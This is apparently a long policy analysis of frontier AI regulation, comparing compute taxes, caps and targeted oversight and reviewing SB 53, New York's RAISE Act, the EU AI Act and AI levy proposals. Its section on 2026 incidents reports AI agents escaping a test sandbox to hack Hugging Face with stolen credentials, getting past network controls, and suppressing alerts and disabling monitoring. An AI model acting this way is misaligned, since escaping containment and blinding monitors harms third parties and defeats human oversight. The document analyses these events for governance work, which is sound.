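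χ(θ) = (*c* + average harm per unit) ÷ θ

Here *c* is the cost of supplying a unit, and θ measures how much a buyer values the good. If χ is still rising at the highest value of θ, the best schedule includes a limit. Below the limit, the best price includes a charge for the average harm done by the buyers who choose each amount. Suppose that a unit of compute costs $10 to supply and that the keenest developers would pay twice as much for it as the next keenest, who do no harm. A limit is then worthwhile if the keenest developers do more than $10 of harm with each unit. If the harm is high enough, the best policy is a ban for everyone.

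When Kang applied the method to Knittel and Sandler's data on Californian cars, the best schedule had no limit. Drivers who valued driving most tended to pollute less per mile, so for most drivers the best tax rate fell as they drove more. This schedule left an average loss of $34.1 million a year, compared with $38.7 million under the best flat tax per mile. Most of the loss remained because mileage only weakly indicates how much a car pollutes per mile.

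For AI, the case for a limit is stronger if the companies that want the most compute also create the most danger with each unit. That seems plausible when comparing frontier developers with start-ups, but less plausible among frontier developers, where compute is a poor guide to how they rank. Kang's model also assumes many buyers, each too small to affect total harm, whereas one frontier developer could cause a disaster alone.

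Bornstein and Bedi describe a common way to set limits, called grandfathering, in which each company's allowance is a fixed percentage of its past use. At 90 percent, a company that used 100 units of compute could use 90, and one that used 10 could use 9. This would restrict harmless small developers and give the largest allowances to the companies that had already grown the most. A common limit avoids that problem, but companies could try to evade it by splitting into subsidiaries. A common limit would also encourage developers to get more from each unit. Bornstein and Bedi argue that American limits on chip exports pushed DeepSeek to find cheaper ways to train its models.

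### Does treating everyone alike prevent evasion?

One argument for applying the same duties to every model is that developers can't avoid them by using slightly less compute. If duties begin at 10²⁶ FLOP, a developer can escape them by stopping its training run just below that number. Identical duties do have this advantage, but a common limit doesn't, because it creates a threshold of its own. Even with identical duties, the law must define an AI developer, and a company that adapts somebody else's model may claim that it isn't one.

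Companies can also follow a rule in form only. Research cited by Johnson and colleagues found that most websites seeking consent under the GDPR made it easier to accept tracking than to refuse. Websites also loaded tracking files before visitors had answered. An AI developer could similarly run every required test but choose the easiest version of each.

Legislators can write a uniform rule without knowing in advance which developers are dangerous, and supporters can also cite this as an advantage. The advantage is smaller when officials enforce the rule. Suppose a regulator can carry out 100 inspections a year and oversees 1,000 developers, four of which create most of the danger. If it chooses at random, it will inspect one of those four about once every two and a half years. Data protection authorities had a similar shortage. In a survey that Johnson and colleagues cite, 21 of 30 national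 authorities said they lacked the staff, money and technical resources they needed.

Uniform duties have a clearer advantage when capabilities spread. Open-weight developers have tended to match leading models within months, and a duty that already covers them applies without a new law or a new list of companies. The GDPR suggests that a large market's rules can affect companies abroad, but that influence depends on the companies wanting customers there. A foreign developer that gives its model away may not care about losing access to that market, and regulators may never find somebody who modifies a downloaded model in private.

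### When uniform rules are the better choice

Suppose a safety test reduces a developer's expected harm by 30 percent. One developer creates $1 billion of expected harm a year, and 200 others create $100,000 each. The test prevents $300 million of expected harm a year at the most dangerous developer but only $30,000 at each of the others.

| Annual cost of the test | Net benefit if all 201 developers must do it | Net benefit if only the dangerous one must |
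|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $105 million | $299 million |
| $20,000 | $302 million | $300 million |

If the test costs $1 million, testing every company still does more good than harm, but it wastes nearly $200 million on companies where the test is not worth its cost. If it costs $20,000, it is worthwhile at every company. Cheap duties are therefore the best candidates for uniform rules. Protecting whistleblowers and reporting harmful incidents, both of which Bommasani and colleagues recommend, may be cheap enough, but long tests by outside specialists probably aren't.

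The second column of net benefits assumes that the regulator knows which developer is dangerous. If its chance of picking the right one were less than about 35 percent, requiring the $1 million test of every developer would be better than requiring it of only one. A more even spread of risk would also favour a uniform rule. If the same total harm came equally from all 201 developers, each test would prevent about $1.5 million of harm, so even the $1 million version would be worth requiring of everyone.

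## How does targeted oversight lower risk, and where does it fall short?

A $1 million safety test is worth requiring of a developer that creates $1 billion of expected harm a year, but not of one that creates $100,000. Targeted oversight reserves such expensive requirements for the few developers that seem most dangerous. A regulator might make them report their plans, let outsiders test their models, or ask permission before a large training run. These measures don't make compute more expensive, so they reduce risk only if they lead someone at the company or in government to make a different decision.

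### From a finding to a different decision

In the original two-group example, the frontier developer uses 100 units of compute that each carry $10 of expected harm, or $1,000 in total. The best flat tax, $1 a unit, brought a net gain of $5. If oversight cuts the harm from each unit by 20 percent and the developer still uses 100 units, expected harm falls to $800, which saves $200 before the cost of the oversight. A 0.5 percent cut would match the gain from the flat tax, and a 5 percent cut would match the gain from the ideal policy, a $10 charge on the frontier developer alone.

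The 20 percent is an invented figure, and the true one depends on several things going right. If an audit has a one-in-five chance of finding a serious weakness, the company repairs one in four of the weaknesses that auditors find, and each repair lowers expected harm by 10 percent, the average cut is

0.2 × 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.005

That is 0.5 percent, so even this rather ineffective audit does as well as the flat tax if it costs nothing. If the audit costs $50, it has to cut harm by 5.5 percent to match the tax.

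Oversight compares less well with a flat tax when the dangerous developer responds strongly to price. In the swapped version of the example, the best flat tax produced a net gain of $405. Oversight would have to cut the harm per unit by more than 40 percent to match that.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes how reporting could grow into government control over training and release. At first, a developer would only tell the government about a planned frontier training run. Later it would have to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, as operators of nuclear power plants do. Eventually a regulator could block the run, as regulators already can with rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. Before a release, the regulator could also demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further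 training.

An inspection could lead a developer to fix a specific problem, such as weak computer security. The research organisation RAND has defined five levels of protection for AI models. When Belfield wrote in 2024, no company had reached the third, which should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. A regulator could require a developer to reach that level before training its next model, and inspectors could check whether it had.

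The regulator would also need to detect unreported training runs. Belfield cites a proposal to send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips in large data centres. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an unreported run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing. Belfield would let companies accumulate many advanced chips only if they complied, which is a much stronger incentive than a small fine.

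### Permission for a few companies, taxes for millions

Millions of drivers each do a little harm by using petrol, and officials could not approve or reject every journey. A tax lets drivers decide which trips to give up. Frontier AI has far fewer decision-makers. Belfield expected regulators to deal with 5 to 10 companies that each train a frontier model once or twice a year, which would mean 5 to 20 decisions annually.

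The damage from similar cars grows roughly in proportion to their number, but the first company to create a dangerous AI ability may add far more risk than the next company to reach it, unless the second has weaker safeguards or publishes its model's weights. A regulator that examines each training run can take this into account, while a tax per unit of compute charges both companies the same rate.

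Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, makes a related case for focusing oversight on frontier AI developers. Because there are few of them, regulators can track what they do without a huge expansion of government. New abilities also tend to appear in their systems first, so supervising them shows officials early what many more people will soon be able to do.

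But the number of decisions stays small only if officials don't have to approve every change. Ball points out that companies update their models almost weekly. Ten companies making one change a week would send a regulator 520 requests a year. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) suggests that developers instead report at regular intervals on any major new abilities they have found. Between reports, they would also disclose any decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a significant risk of severe harm, whether or not it involved a "new" model.

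Mistakes do more harm under a permission system than under a modest tax. A developer with a very valuable use for its compute can still pay a tax that is set too high, but it can't pay to overturn a mistaken refusal. The system also becomes less practical as more developers reach the frontier. Belfield acknowledges that the case for it would be much weaker if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, let smaller groups build frontier models.

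### How laws choose their targets

Legislators have mostly chosen their targets by training compute and revenue. As Caputo explains, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, but the European Commission can also designate models itself. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies above 10²⁶ FLOP and puts heavier duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act uses the same two thresholds, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Ball and Ramakrishnan, in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, propose using a company's spending instead.

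| Law or proposal | Who has the main duties | Main duties | Highest penalty | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, or that the Commission designates | Test models, reduce systemic risks, secure the model, report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force; the Act allows these fines from August 2026 |
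| California, SB 53 | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ FLOP and revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same as California | Similar framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Signed; takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
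| Carnegie proposal | Companies spending over $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development | Left open, from disclosure to constant inspection | Left open | Proposal |

Three states have laws that require safety frameworks, according to *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* by ARI, an American advocacy group. Some early state bills were stricter. In 2025, Bommasani and colleagues described bills in Illinois and New York that would have required frontier companies to undergo annual outside audits.

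Regulators can know a model's training compute early, but Belfield notes that they often learn what it can do only after training or even release. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, adds that a high compute threshold automatically exempts small developers, because the largest training runs cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars.

Ball and Ramakrishnan think training compute will become increasingly hard to define. Developers use models to generate training data for other models, and legislators have to decide whether to count the compute this uses. Some runs fail and restart from an earlier point, and future models may keep learning while customers use them. If two states count compute differently, the law could cover a model in one state but not in the other. SB 53 settles part of this by counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning,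 but its definition doesn't mention the compute used to generate data.

A compute threshold can also miss strong models. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, which outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and programming but almost certainly used less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

Revenue is easier to check, but it measures sales rather than danger. A new company with $5 billion from investors and no customers could train a model above 10²⁶ FLOP. Under SB 53, it would have to publish some basic facts about the model at release and report critical incidents. But it would not need a safety framework, and the civil penalty applies only to developers above the revenue line. New York's legislators had planned to identify large developers by compute. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports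 that they replaced this test with California's revenue test.

The Carnegie proposal would cover the same start-up once it spent, or planned to spend, more than $1 billion in a year on research and development. Its duties could then extend to the company's conduct as a whole. Rules that apply to each model separately could miss several dangers. For example, a developer might fail to vet employees who could sabotage its safety systems, or let a rival steal a powerful training method. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart, if one is a highly capable agent and the other can explain how to make a biological weapon.

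Ball and Ramakrishnan compare their approach with financial regulation, where many duties depend on a company's size because its products change quickly. Drug regulators, by contrast, approve individual products. Unlike most drugs, an AI service can become more dangerous after its release, because its developer keeps changing it and attackers keep finding new ways to misuse it.

SB 53 falls between the two approaches. It identifies companies, but most of its duties apply only to their models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A covered company could release a smaller model with dangerous abilities without having to publish a transparency report on it. The law encourages but doesn't require developers to report incidents involving such models.

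Tested capability seems the most direct trigger for oversight, since legislators care about dangerous abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan have two main objections. Researchers still disagree about how to measure abilities such as deception, especially while a model is in training. And if duties begin when a company discovers a dangerous ability, the company has a reason not to look for one.

Outside testers could look instead, but the law has to decide which companies must admit them before there are any test results. It therefore has to base that decision on something else, such as spending or compute. The test results can then determine what each company has to do.

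### What developers owe, and what it costs to ignore the law

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must publish a framework describing how it identifies dangerous abilities, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased models from theft and manages the risk from using its models internally. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries about internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses.

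New York's duties are similar, but according to Wiley Rein, a new office in the state's financial regulator will receive the reports and can write further rules. Large developers must also tell this office who owns 5 percent or more of the company.

Neither state requires developers to get approval before training or releasing a model. Each developer writes its own framework, and the state can penalise the developer for violating it. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* objects that no law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate, and that each of the three leading developers has abandoned or worked around some of its safety commitments in the past two years. The EU's duty to reduce systemic risks comes closer to requiring adequate practices. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, also came closer, as it would have required developers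 to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or damage above $500 million.

A developer that finds its SB 53 framework inconvenient can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. This constraint is weak, but it probably has some value because employees, journalists and customers can see what the company has dropped, and the company risks a penalty if it misleads them about its compliance.

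The penalties are small for companies of this size. At its recent rate, Anthropic spends $1 million on compute and infrastructure in about 13 minutes. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments to SB 53 lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million. Morrison Foerster reports that New York also cut its maximums, from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

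The EU's maximum fine is far higher, at 3 percent of revenue, or $1.2 billion for a company with $40 billion in revenue. But in Gan's racing model, arriving one month earlier could be worth nearly $14 billion to a company with $500 billion at stake. If a developer could gain a month by ignoring its duties, even the maximum EU fine would offset less than a tenth of the benefit. A regulator that could delay the release itself would have much more influence.

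### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its models in an environment it believed was isolated. Its agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

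According to OpenAI's technical report and Fortune's coverage, the attack took place from July 11 to 13, and Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible only on July 20, four days after that disclosure, and announced this the next day.

Faster reporting rules would not have helped much. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical incident after discovering it, and New York gives them 72 hours after they determine that one has occurred or have good reason to believe so. OpenAI disclosed the attack publicly within a day of discovering it, but that was ten days after the attack began. To shorten that period, a regulator would have to require better monitoring of tests while they run, perhaps by people outside the company.

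It is also unclear whether SB 53 required a report at all. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, amendments narrowed some types of critical incident to those that result in harm. A loss of control, for example, counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the public accounts of the attack mention neither. An incident can also count if a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI's duty to report probably depended on whether its agents had deceived it in this way.

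Other incidents were similar. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that OpenAI's agents interacted unexpectedly with the websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. OpenAI disclosed this in September after reviewing its models' behaviour. In July, Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during misconfigured security tests, some dating back to April. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) refers more generally to serious cyber incidents at several frontier developers.

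OpenAI changed some of its practices. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the company promised stronger controls on agents, more isolated test environments and more money for stopping misbehaviour quickly. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks. In September, after an agent got past another network control, the company said it would pause most other work in which its most capable models use tools, according to the Press Trust of India.

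California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in September, served a subpoena on September 30 and sued on November 16, about four months after the attack. The August pause came before all three steps, so it is weak evidence that state oversight changed the company's behaviour. Fear of lawsuits or new laws may still have influenced OpenAI, but so may embarrassment or concern about what its agents had done.

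California's suit against OpenAI could achieve more than SB 53's penalties. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Attorney General Bonta accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law. Both claims rest on law that applies to businesses generally. He wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the practices he considers dangerous. Bonta calls the Hugging Face attack one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. No court has ruled yet.

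These events show that outside pressure and a company's own alarm can lead to new safeguards, but not how much those safeguards reduce harm. To measure that, researchers would need to compare the number of unauthorised actions in similar tests before and after the changes. A simple count of incidents would be misleading, because a company that improves its monitoring will find more of them even if its agents behave better. California's first anonymised summary of critical incidents is not due until 2027, and New York's not until 2028.

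The best evidence that legal limits can work, such as the fall in car exhaust since 1967, comes from other industries. Inspectors can measure exhaust, but they have no comparable way to measure the chance that an AI agent will escape from a test, so the 20 percent cut in the example remains an assumption.

### The White House Accord and outside evaluators

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceX, Meta, Anthropic, Nvidia and Google signed the White House Accord on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for advanced AI. CBS News describes the accord as a statement of principles under which the companies voluntarily accept "robust internal controls". The Associated Press reported that it also covers an external auditor and a board committee.

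The accord is well targeted because its signatories include all five developers in Epoch AI's estimates of compute use. But nobody can enforce it in court, and it doesn't cover the Chinese companies whose open-weight models have come closest to the frontier. An external auditor would help if it could examine a company's tests while they were running and report serious problems to someone who could stop them. An auditor that only checked whether the company had written procedures would probably have missed the escape in July.

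Anthropic made a more specific promise in September, to embed outside evaluators in the company. OpenAI pledged to do the same, the news agency ANI reported. Embedded evaluators could see how a company uses its models internally, which tests of released models can't reveal. Their value depends on terms such as whether they can read monitoring logs, publish without the company's consent and keep their access after criticising it.

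A company can withdraw a voluntary pledge, but SB 53 offers a modest way to make one binding. If a large developer's published framework includes a promise to admit evaluators, the developer must legally keep that promise until it openly changes the framework.

The federal government may already be using a stronger and less visible form of oversight. ARI claims that the Trump administration regularly blocks the release of frontier models under criteria it has not specified. If that is true, the United States has something like a permission system, but developers can't prepare for tests they don't know about, and outsiders can't judge whether officials are blocking the right models.

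### Expertise, information and capture

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that existing government institutions are poorly equipped to evaluate the risks of frontier AI. As one possible model, it points to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-run body that regulates American stockbrokers. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reports that federal officials are considering a similar self-regulatory organisation for AI. Every frontier developer would have to follow its rules, but could appeal to a supervising agency and then to a federal court.

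Such a body could hire people who understand frontier systems and update its rules faster than a legislature. The main danger is capture, which happens when a regulator comes to serve the companies it supervises. Capture is more likely when there are only a handful of companies, because they provide the experts, the information and the regulators' future jobs. The companies might write lenient rules for themselves or demanding ones that keep out new competitors. Lawfare proposes designing both the body's governance and its relationship with the supervising agency to guard against these problems. That is sensible, but the agency will need its own experts to notice when a technical rule is too weak.

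Ball proposes several private certifiers, licensed by the government, instead of a single regulator. Developers could choose whether to take part, and those that met a certifier's standards would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Competition could encourage certifiers to find cheaper and better ways of checking safety, but it could also encourage them to be lenient with their clients. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this leniency.

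A harder problem for the scheme is that the most reckless developers might not join, because legal protection is of little use to a company that expects a disaster to bankrupt it anyway. The offer also concerns misuse by customers, so it gives developers less reason to prevent incidents caused by their own agents, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

Even expert regulators depend on what companies tell them. Bonta's office says OpenAI hasn't answered detailed questions about attacks by its agents, according to the Los Angeles Times, so the office doesn't know how large the problem is. SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets and security details from published documents, but they must keep the full versions for five years. Companies may not know everything themselves. In October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring,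 according to the Associated Press's description of the complaint.

Experts disagree about how far inspection could solve this. Koonin (2026), a physicist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, argues that verification problems make enforcing AI rules fundamentally different from enforcing rules on earlier technologies with both civilian and military uses. Belfield is more hopeful because the AI supply chain is concentrated. Many steps involve only one to three companies, while each type of equipment on the international list of nuclear exports has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

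Belfield's point is strongest for finding large training runs. It applies much less to judging whether a finished model is safe, because counting chips doesn't show an inspector how a model will behave. A regulator could therefore be fairly confident about who the frontier developers are and still be badly mistaken about which is most dangerous.

Employees can fill some of these gaps. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees who warn the authorities of a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that a warning contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. But this protects only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing critical safety risks. An engineer who finds a problem while making a model faster would have to rely on California's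 general whistleblower law.

### Staying under the line

A developer can stay below a compute threshold by stopping its training run early. In the two-group example, suppose oversight begins at 95 units. A developer that stays at 100 units under oversight does $800 of expected harm. If it cuts back to 90 units to avoid oversight, each unit still does $10 of expected harm, for a total of $900. The smaller run uses less compute but does $100 more expected harm than the larger run under oversight.

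Outsiders may not notice if a company shortens a training run to stay under a compute threshold, because their estimates of training compute are rough. Epoch AI can't be sure, for example, that Claude Opus 4 was above SB 53's threshold. The company can also make up for the shorter run by letting the finished model reason for longer.

A developer could also avoid a rule by splitting itself up. One that spends $3 billion a year on research could become four companies that spend $750 million each, all below the Carnegie proposal's threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to deal with this. Banking regulators, for example, can treat companies under common control as one. SB 53 similarly combines the revenue of a developer and its affiliates. With so few frontier companies, a sudden reorganisation would also be easy to spot.

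This reply is less convincing when several companies contribute to the same system. One may train a model, another adapt it, and a third turn it into an agent with access to people's computers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the RAISE Act does not cover companies that only use, host or build applications on other companies' models. That exemption spares thousands of harmless businesses, but it may also leave out the company whose software turns a useful model into a dangerous agent.

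### Danger from developers below the line

Targeted oversight loses some of its advantage over a flat tax as dangerous abilities spread to small developers. Suppose each of the small developers' 100 units now causes $5 of expected harm instead of none, while each of the frontier developer's units still causes $10. The table compares the best flat tax with oversight that cuts the frontier developer's harm per unit by 20 percent.

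| Harm per unit at small developers | Best flat tax | Net gain from the flat tax | Gain from oversight, before its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1.00 | $5 | $200 |
| $5 | $5.50 | $151 | $200 |
| $10 | $10.00 | $500 | $200 |

The flat tax improves because small developers' use of compute now poses some danger, and they cut it sharply when the price rises. At $10 of harm per unit, the tax does better than oversight of the frontier developer alone. This assumes that every small developer pays the tax, but a developer abroad or someone running a downloaded model on existing hardware might pay nothing.

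California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risks and that the state may then need further laws. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions. It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law applies to them and whether outsiders can verify this.

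Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to dangerous models from developers far behind the frontier. If only a few companies made hazardous biological models, the government could supervise them under a separate law. Once many people had such models, strict limits on owning them would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international cooperation. They suggest spending heavily on making essential infrastructure harder to attack, partly by using frontier models.

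In an essay quoted by the Los Angeles Times, OpenAI's leaders make a similar argument for resilience, which they compare to seat belts and better roads. They also use the argument to support giving many people access to powerful AI, which is in the company's commercial interest. The comparison is weaker for open-weight models, because a carmaker can recall a dangerous car but a developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

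Supervising frontier developers can still give defenders time to prepare, but perhaps only four to seven months, which is how long open-weight models have recently taken to match leading models' hacking abilities. Under SB 53's default schedule, the state might wait three months for a developer's assessment of the risks from internal use, and much of the defenders' time to prepare could be gone by then.

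## Can a levy be aimed at the riskiest developers or pay for their oversight?

Very few of the AI levies that American politicians and economists proposed in 2025 and 2026 concern severe risk. Most would raise money for workers, public services or people who live near data centres. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), a survey published by Vanderbilt University in October 2026, lists options from a fee on data centres' water to a tax on robotaxis. Its summary gives the aims as making companies pay their fair share, covering the costs that data centres impose on communities, discouraging layoffs and speculative investment, and checking private power, and doesn't mention catastrophe. The Brookings Institution published another survey of the field, *Taxing artificial intelligence* (Patel and Mathur, 2026), the same month.

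### What the proposals are for

Several senators want an excise tax (a tax on a particular good or activity) on data centres. Elizabeth Warren would tax data centres' energy use and spend the money on health care, jobs and education (Roll Call, *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes*, 2026). Ron Wyden, who will chair the Senate's tax committee from January 2027, first proposed a data-centre tax in August (Becker, *Wyden proposes new taxes on data centers*, 2026). His draft bill would tax data centres' gross revenue, at a higher rate for those that hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) use (Mayer Brown, *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress*, 2026). The draft does not specify the rates, while Ruben Gallego proposes 10 percent.

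A small tax on revenue can be a large tax on profit. If a data centre makes $10 of profit on every $100 of revenue, a 3 percent revenue tax takes $3, or 30 percent of the profit. Cato Institute's *Senator Wyden's Data Center Tax Bill Mistakes REITs for an AI Subsidy* warns that even a "low single-digit rate" could push total taxes above 100 percent of profits in some parts of the country. Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026) predicts that cuts to data centres' tax breaks will pass more easily than the whole package. Senator Mark Warner has proposed one such cut, which would raise an estimated $29.9 billion over ten years. This is about $3 billion a year from the whole industry, less than a tenth of what Anthropic alone now spends on compute and infrastructure.

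Other politicians would tax tokens, including Michigan state senator Mallory McMorrow, who would spend the money on apprenticeships. Irwin and colleagues also propose a token tax, to replace lost public revenue. Cloud companies would check the number of tokens a developer reports. If a cloud company couldn't verify the count from outside the model, it would apply a standard rate based on average use. It would examine the model's internal workings only if that failed. This procedure could measure how much a model is used, but not how dangerous it is.

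Korinek and Lockwood would tax AI services that people buy and leave compute mostly untaxed while humans remain the main consumers. They would tax compute if AI systems came to own most capital and reinvested most of what they produced. In their simplest model of that economy, the best annual tax rate on AI-owned capital is 1 − β, where β is the value people put on consumption next year relative to this year. If β is 0.96, the rate is 4 percent. The formula has no term for danger.

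Bernie Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act comes closer to dealing with severe risk. According to Reason's critical article *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month*, companies in AI and related industries with at least $200 million in annual gross receipts would have to give the government half their stock. The fund would pay out 5 percent of its value each year. Sanders estimates that it would be worth $7 trillion, so each resident would get about $1,000 a year, rather than the $1,000 a month in the headline.

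The government would also appoint directors in proportion to its stake, and they could vote only to serve listed public interests, including safety, even when this reduced profits. Directors with half the votes might block a dangerous training run, which a tax can't do. But careful and careless companies would give up the same share, and the bill would cover Dell and Tesla as well as OpenAI. The commission in charge must include experts on labour, national security and privacy, among other subjects, but the bill doesn't require one on AI safety.

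Some supporters of a compute tax want to slow AI down. The Nobel laureate Simon Johnson calls it a "sensible policy lever to slow down automation", as Economic Forces reports. But he is concerned about jobs, and slower adoption of AI by companies would not necessarily delay the training of dangerous models.

Faivre and Cen are unusual in treating money for oversight as one of the main reasons to tax AI. For catastrophic risks from large models, they suggest taxing unusually high profits. But Ramzanali points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable, so for now this tax would miss some of the companies it is meant for. The clearest proposal aimed at severe risk comes from Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford's business school, who suggests that a tax on GPUs could fund safety research (Stanford GSB, 2026).

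| Proposal | What it would charge | Main purpose | Aimed at severe risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warren | Data centres' energy use | Health care, jobs and education | No |
| Wyden, Gallego | Data centres' gross revenue | Revenue and fewer tax breaks | No |
| McMorrow, Irwin and colleagues | Tokens | Support for workers, public revenue | No |
| Korinek and Lockwood | AI services, and later AI-owned capital | Revenue and redistribution | No |
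| Sanders | Half of each company's stock | Payments to residents, public control | Partly, through votes on safety |
| Faivre and Cen | Various, depending on the harm | Less harm, redistribution, oversight | Partly |
| Jones | GPUs | Safety research | Yes |

### Does taxing compute waste output?

In his Economic Forces essay, the economist Brian Albrecht bases his main objection on a 1971 result by Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees. They showed that a government in need of revenue should generally tax final consumption rather than businesses' inputs. Albrecht expects compute to become an input to almost everything, from drug discovery to weather forecasts, so a tax on it would make the whole economy less productive. Korinek and Lockwood rely on the same result.

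Suppose a drug company can analyse some data with $100 of compute or $105 of staff time. A 10 percent tax raises the price of the compute to $110, so the company uses staff. The analysis then costs $5 more than it would have without the tax, and the government collects nothing. Cato Institute (2026) adds that such costs build up through later stages of production, so the final price includes a hidden tax that depends on the number of stages.

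The answer changes if the compute causes harm that its price leaves out. If the $100 of compute also does $8 of expected harm to other people, its true cost is $108, and switching to staff saves $3. Diamond's 1973 formula for corrective taxes covers this case. It doesn't conflict with his earlier result, which is about raising revenue. Korinek and Lockwood allow a similar exception for taxes that steer technology away from replacing workers.

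This defence applies only to compute that does harm. If the danger comes from frontier training and the drug company's analysis is harmless, taxing the analysis still wastes $5. Albrecht's objection is therefore a strong argument against a broad compute tax but a weak one against a charge on the most dangerous training runs.

The blogger Bayesian Investor gives a different reply to Albrecht. He accepts that a compute tax is inefficient but wants a temporary one in case AI suddenly replaces so many workers that falling tax revenue leads to a debt crisis. Even with a 30 percent value-added tax, a 2 percent land tax and a 35 percent corporate tax, he expects a gap of a trillion dollars. He wants the compute tax for emergency revenue and regards slower adoption of robots as only a minor bonus, so his case would be the same if advanced AI were perfectly safe.

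### Charging large developers more

A tax can spare harmless users by charging only for compute above a threshold. In the two-group example, each of the frontier developer's 100 units does $10 of harm, and the small developers' units do none. If every company pays $10 for each unit above 60, the frontier developer cuts back to the ideal 90 units and pays $300. The small developers use only 10 units each, so they pay nothing. A $10 tax on every unit would cost the frontier developer $900 but lead to the same cut, because its decision depends on the charge for the last unit.

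The design works badly if crossing the threshold makes every unit taxable. Going from 60 units to 90 would then cost the developer $900 in tax, but the extra 30 units are worth only $750 to it after chip costs, so it stops at 60. Society loses $750 of useful computing to avoid $300 of harm, a net loss of $450, compared with $50 under no tax.

The rate can also rise gradually as a developer uses more compute. In the earlier comparison of taxes and caps, marginal harm rose by $4 a unit after the first 75, and a $5 error in officials' estimate of compute's value led the developer to use 85 or 75 units under a $20 tax. If the tax on each unit instead equals the harm from that unit, the developer uses the ideal amount in both cases, which is 81 units when compute is worth more than officials think and 79 when it is worth less. Officials no longer need to know what compute is worth, but they need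 to know how harm rises with scale.

Wyden's higher rate for hyperscalers is a crude version of a rising rate because it depends on the size of the cloud company. A data centre would pay the same rate whether it trained a frontier model or stored photos. Even if the rate were based on each developer's own training compute, two equally large developers would pay the same amount despite one having much weaker security.

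### A rate that falls with measured risk

A levy could reward better security directly if the rate depended on an audit. The simplest formula is

tax = units of compute × measured harm per unit

Suppose the frontier developer could spend $200 on safety work that lowers expected harm from $10 to $7 a unit. The table compares a flat tax of $10 with a risk-rated tax. The developer's gain is the value of its computing minus what it spends on chips, tax and safety work.

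| | Tax per unit | Units used | Tax paid | Developer's gain | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety work, either tax | $10 | 90 | $900 | $4,050 | $900 |
| Safety work, flat tax | $10 | 90 | $900 | $3,850 | $630 |
| Safety work, risk-rated tax | $7 | 93 | $651 | $4,124.50 | $651 |

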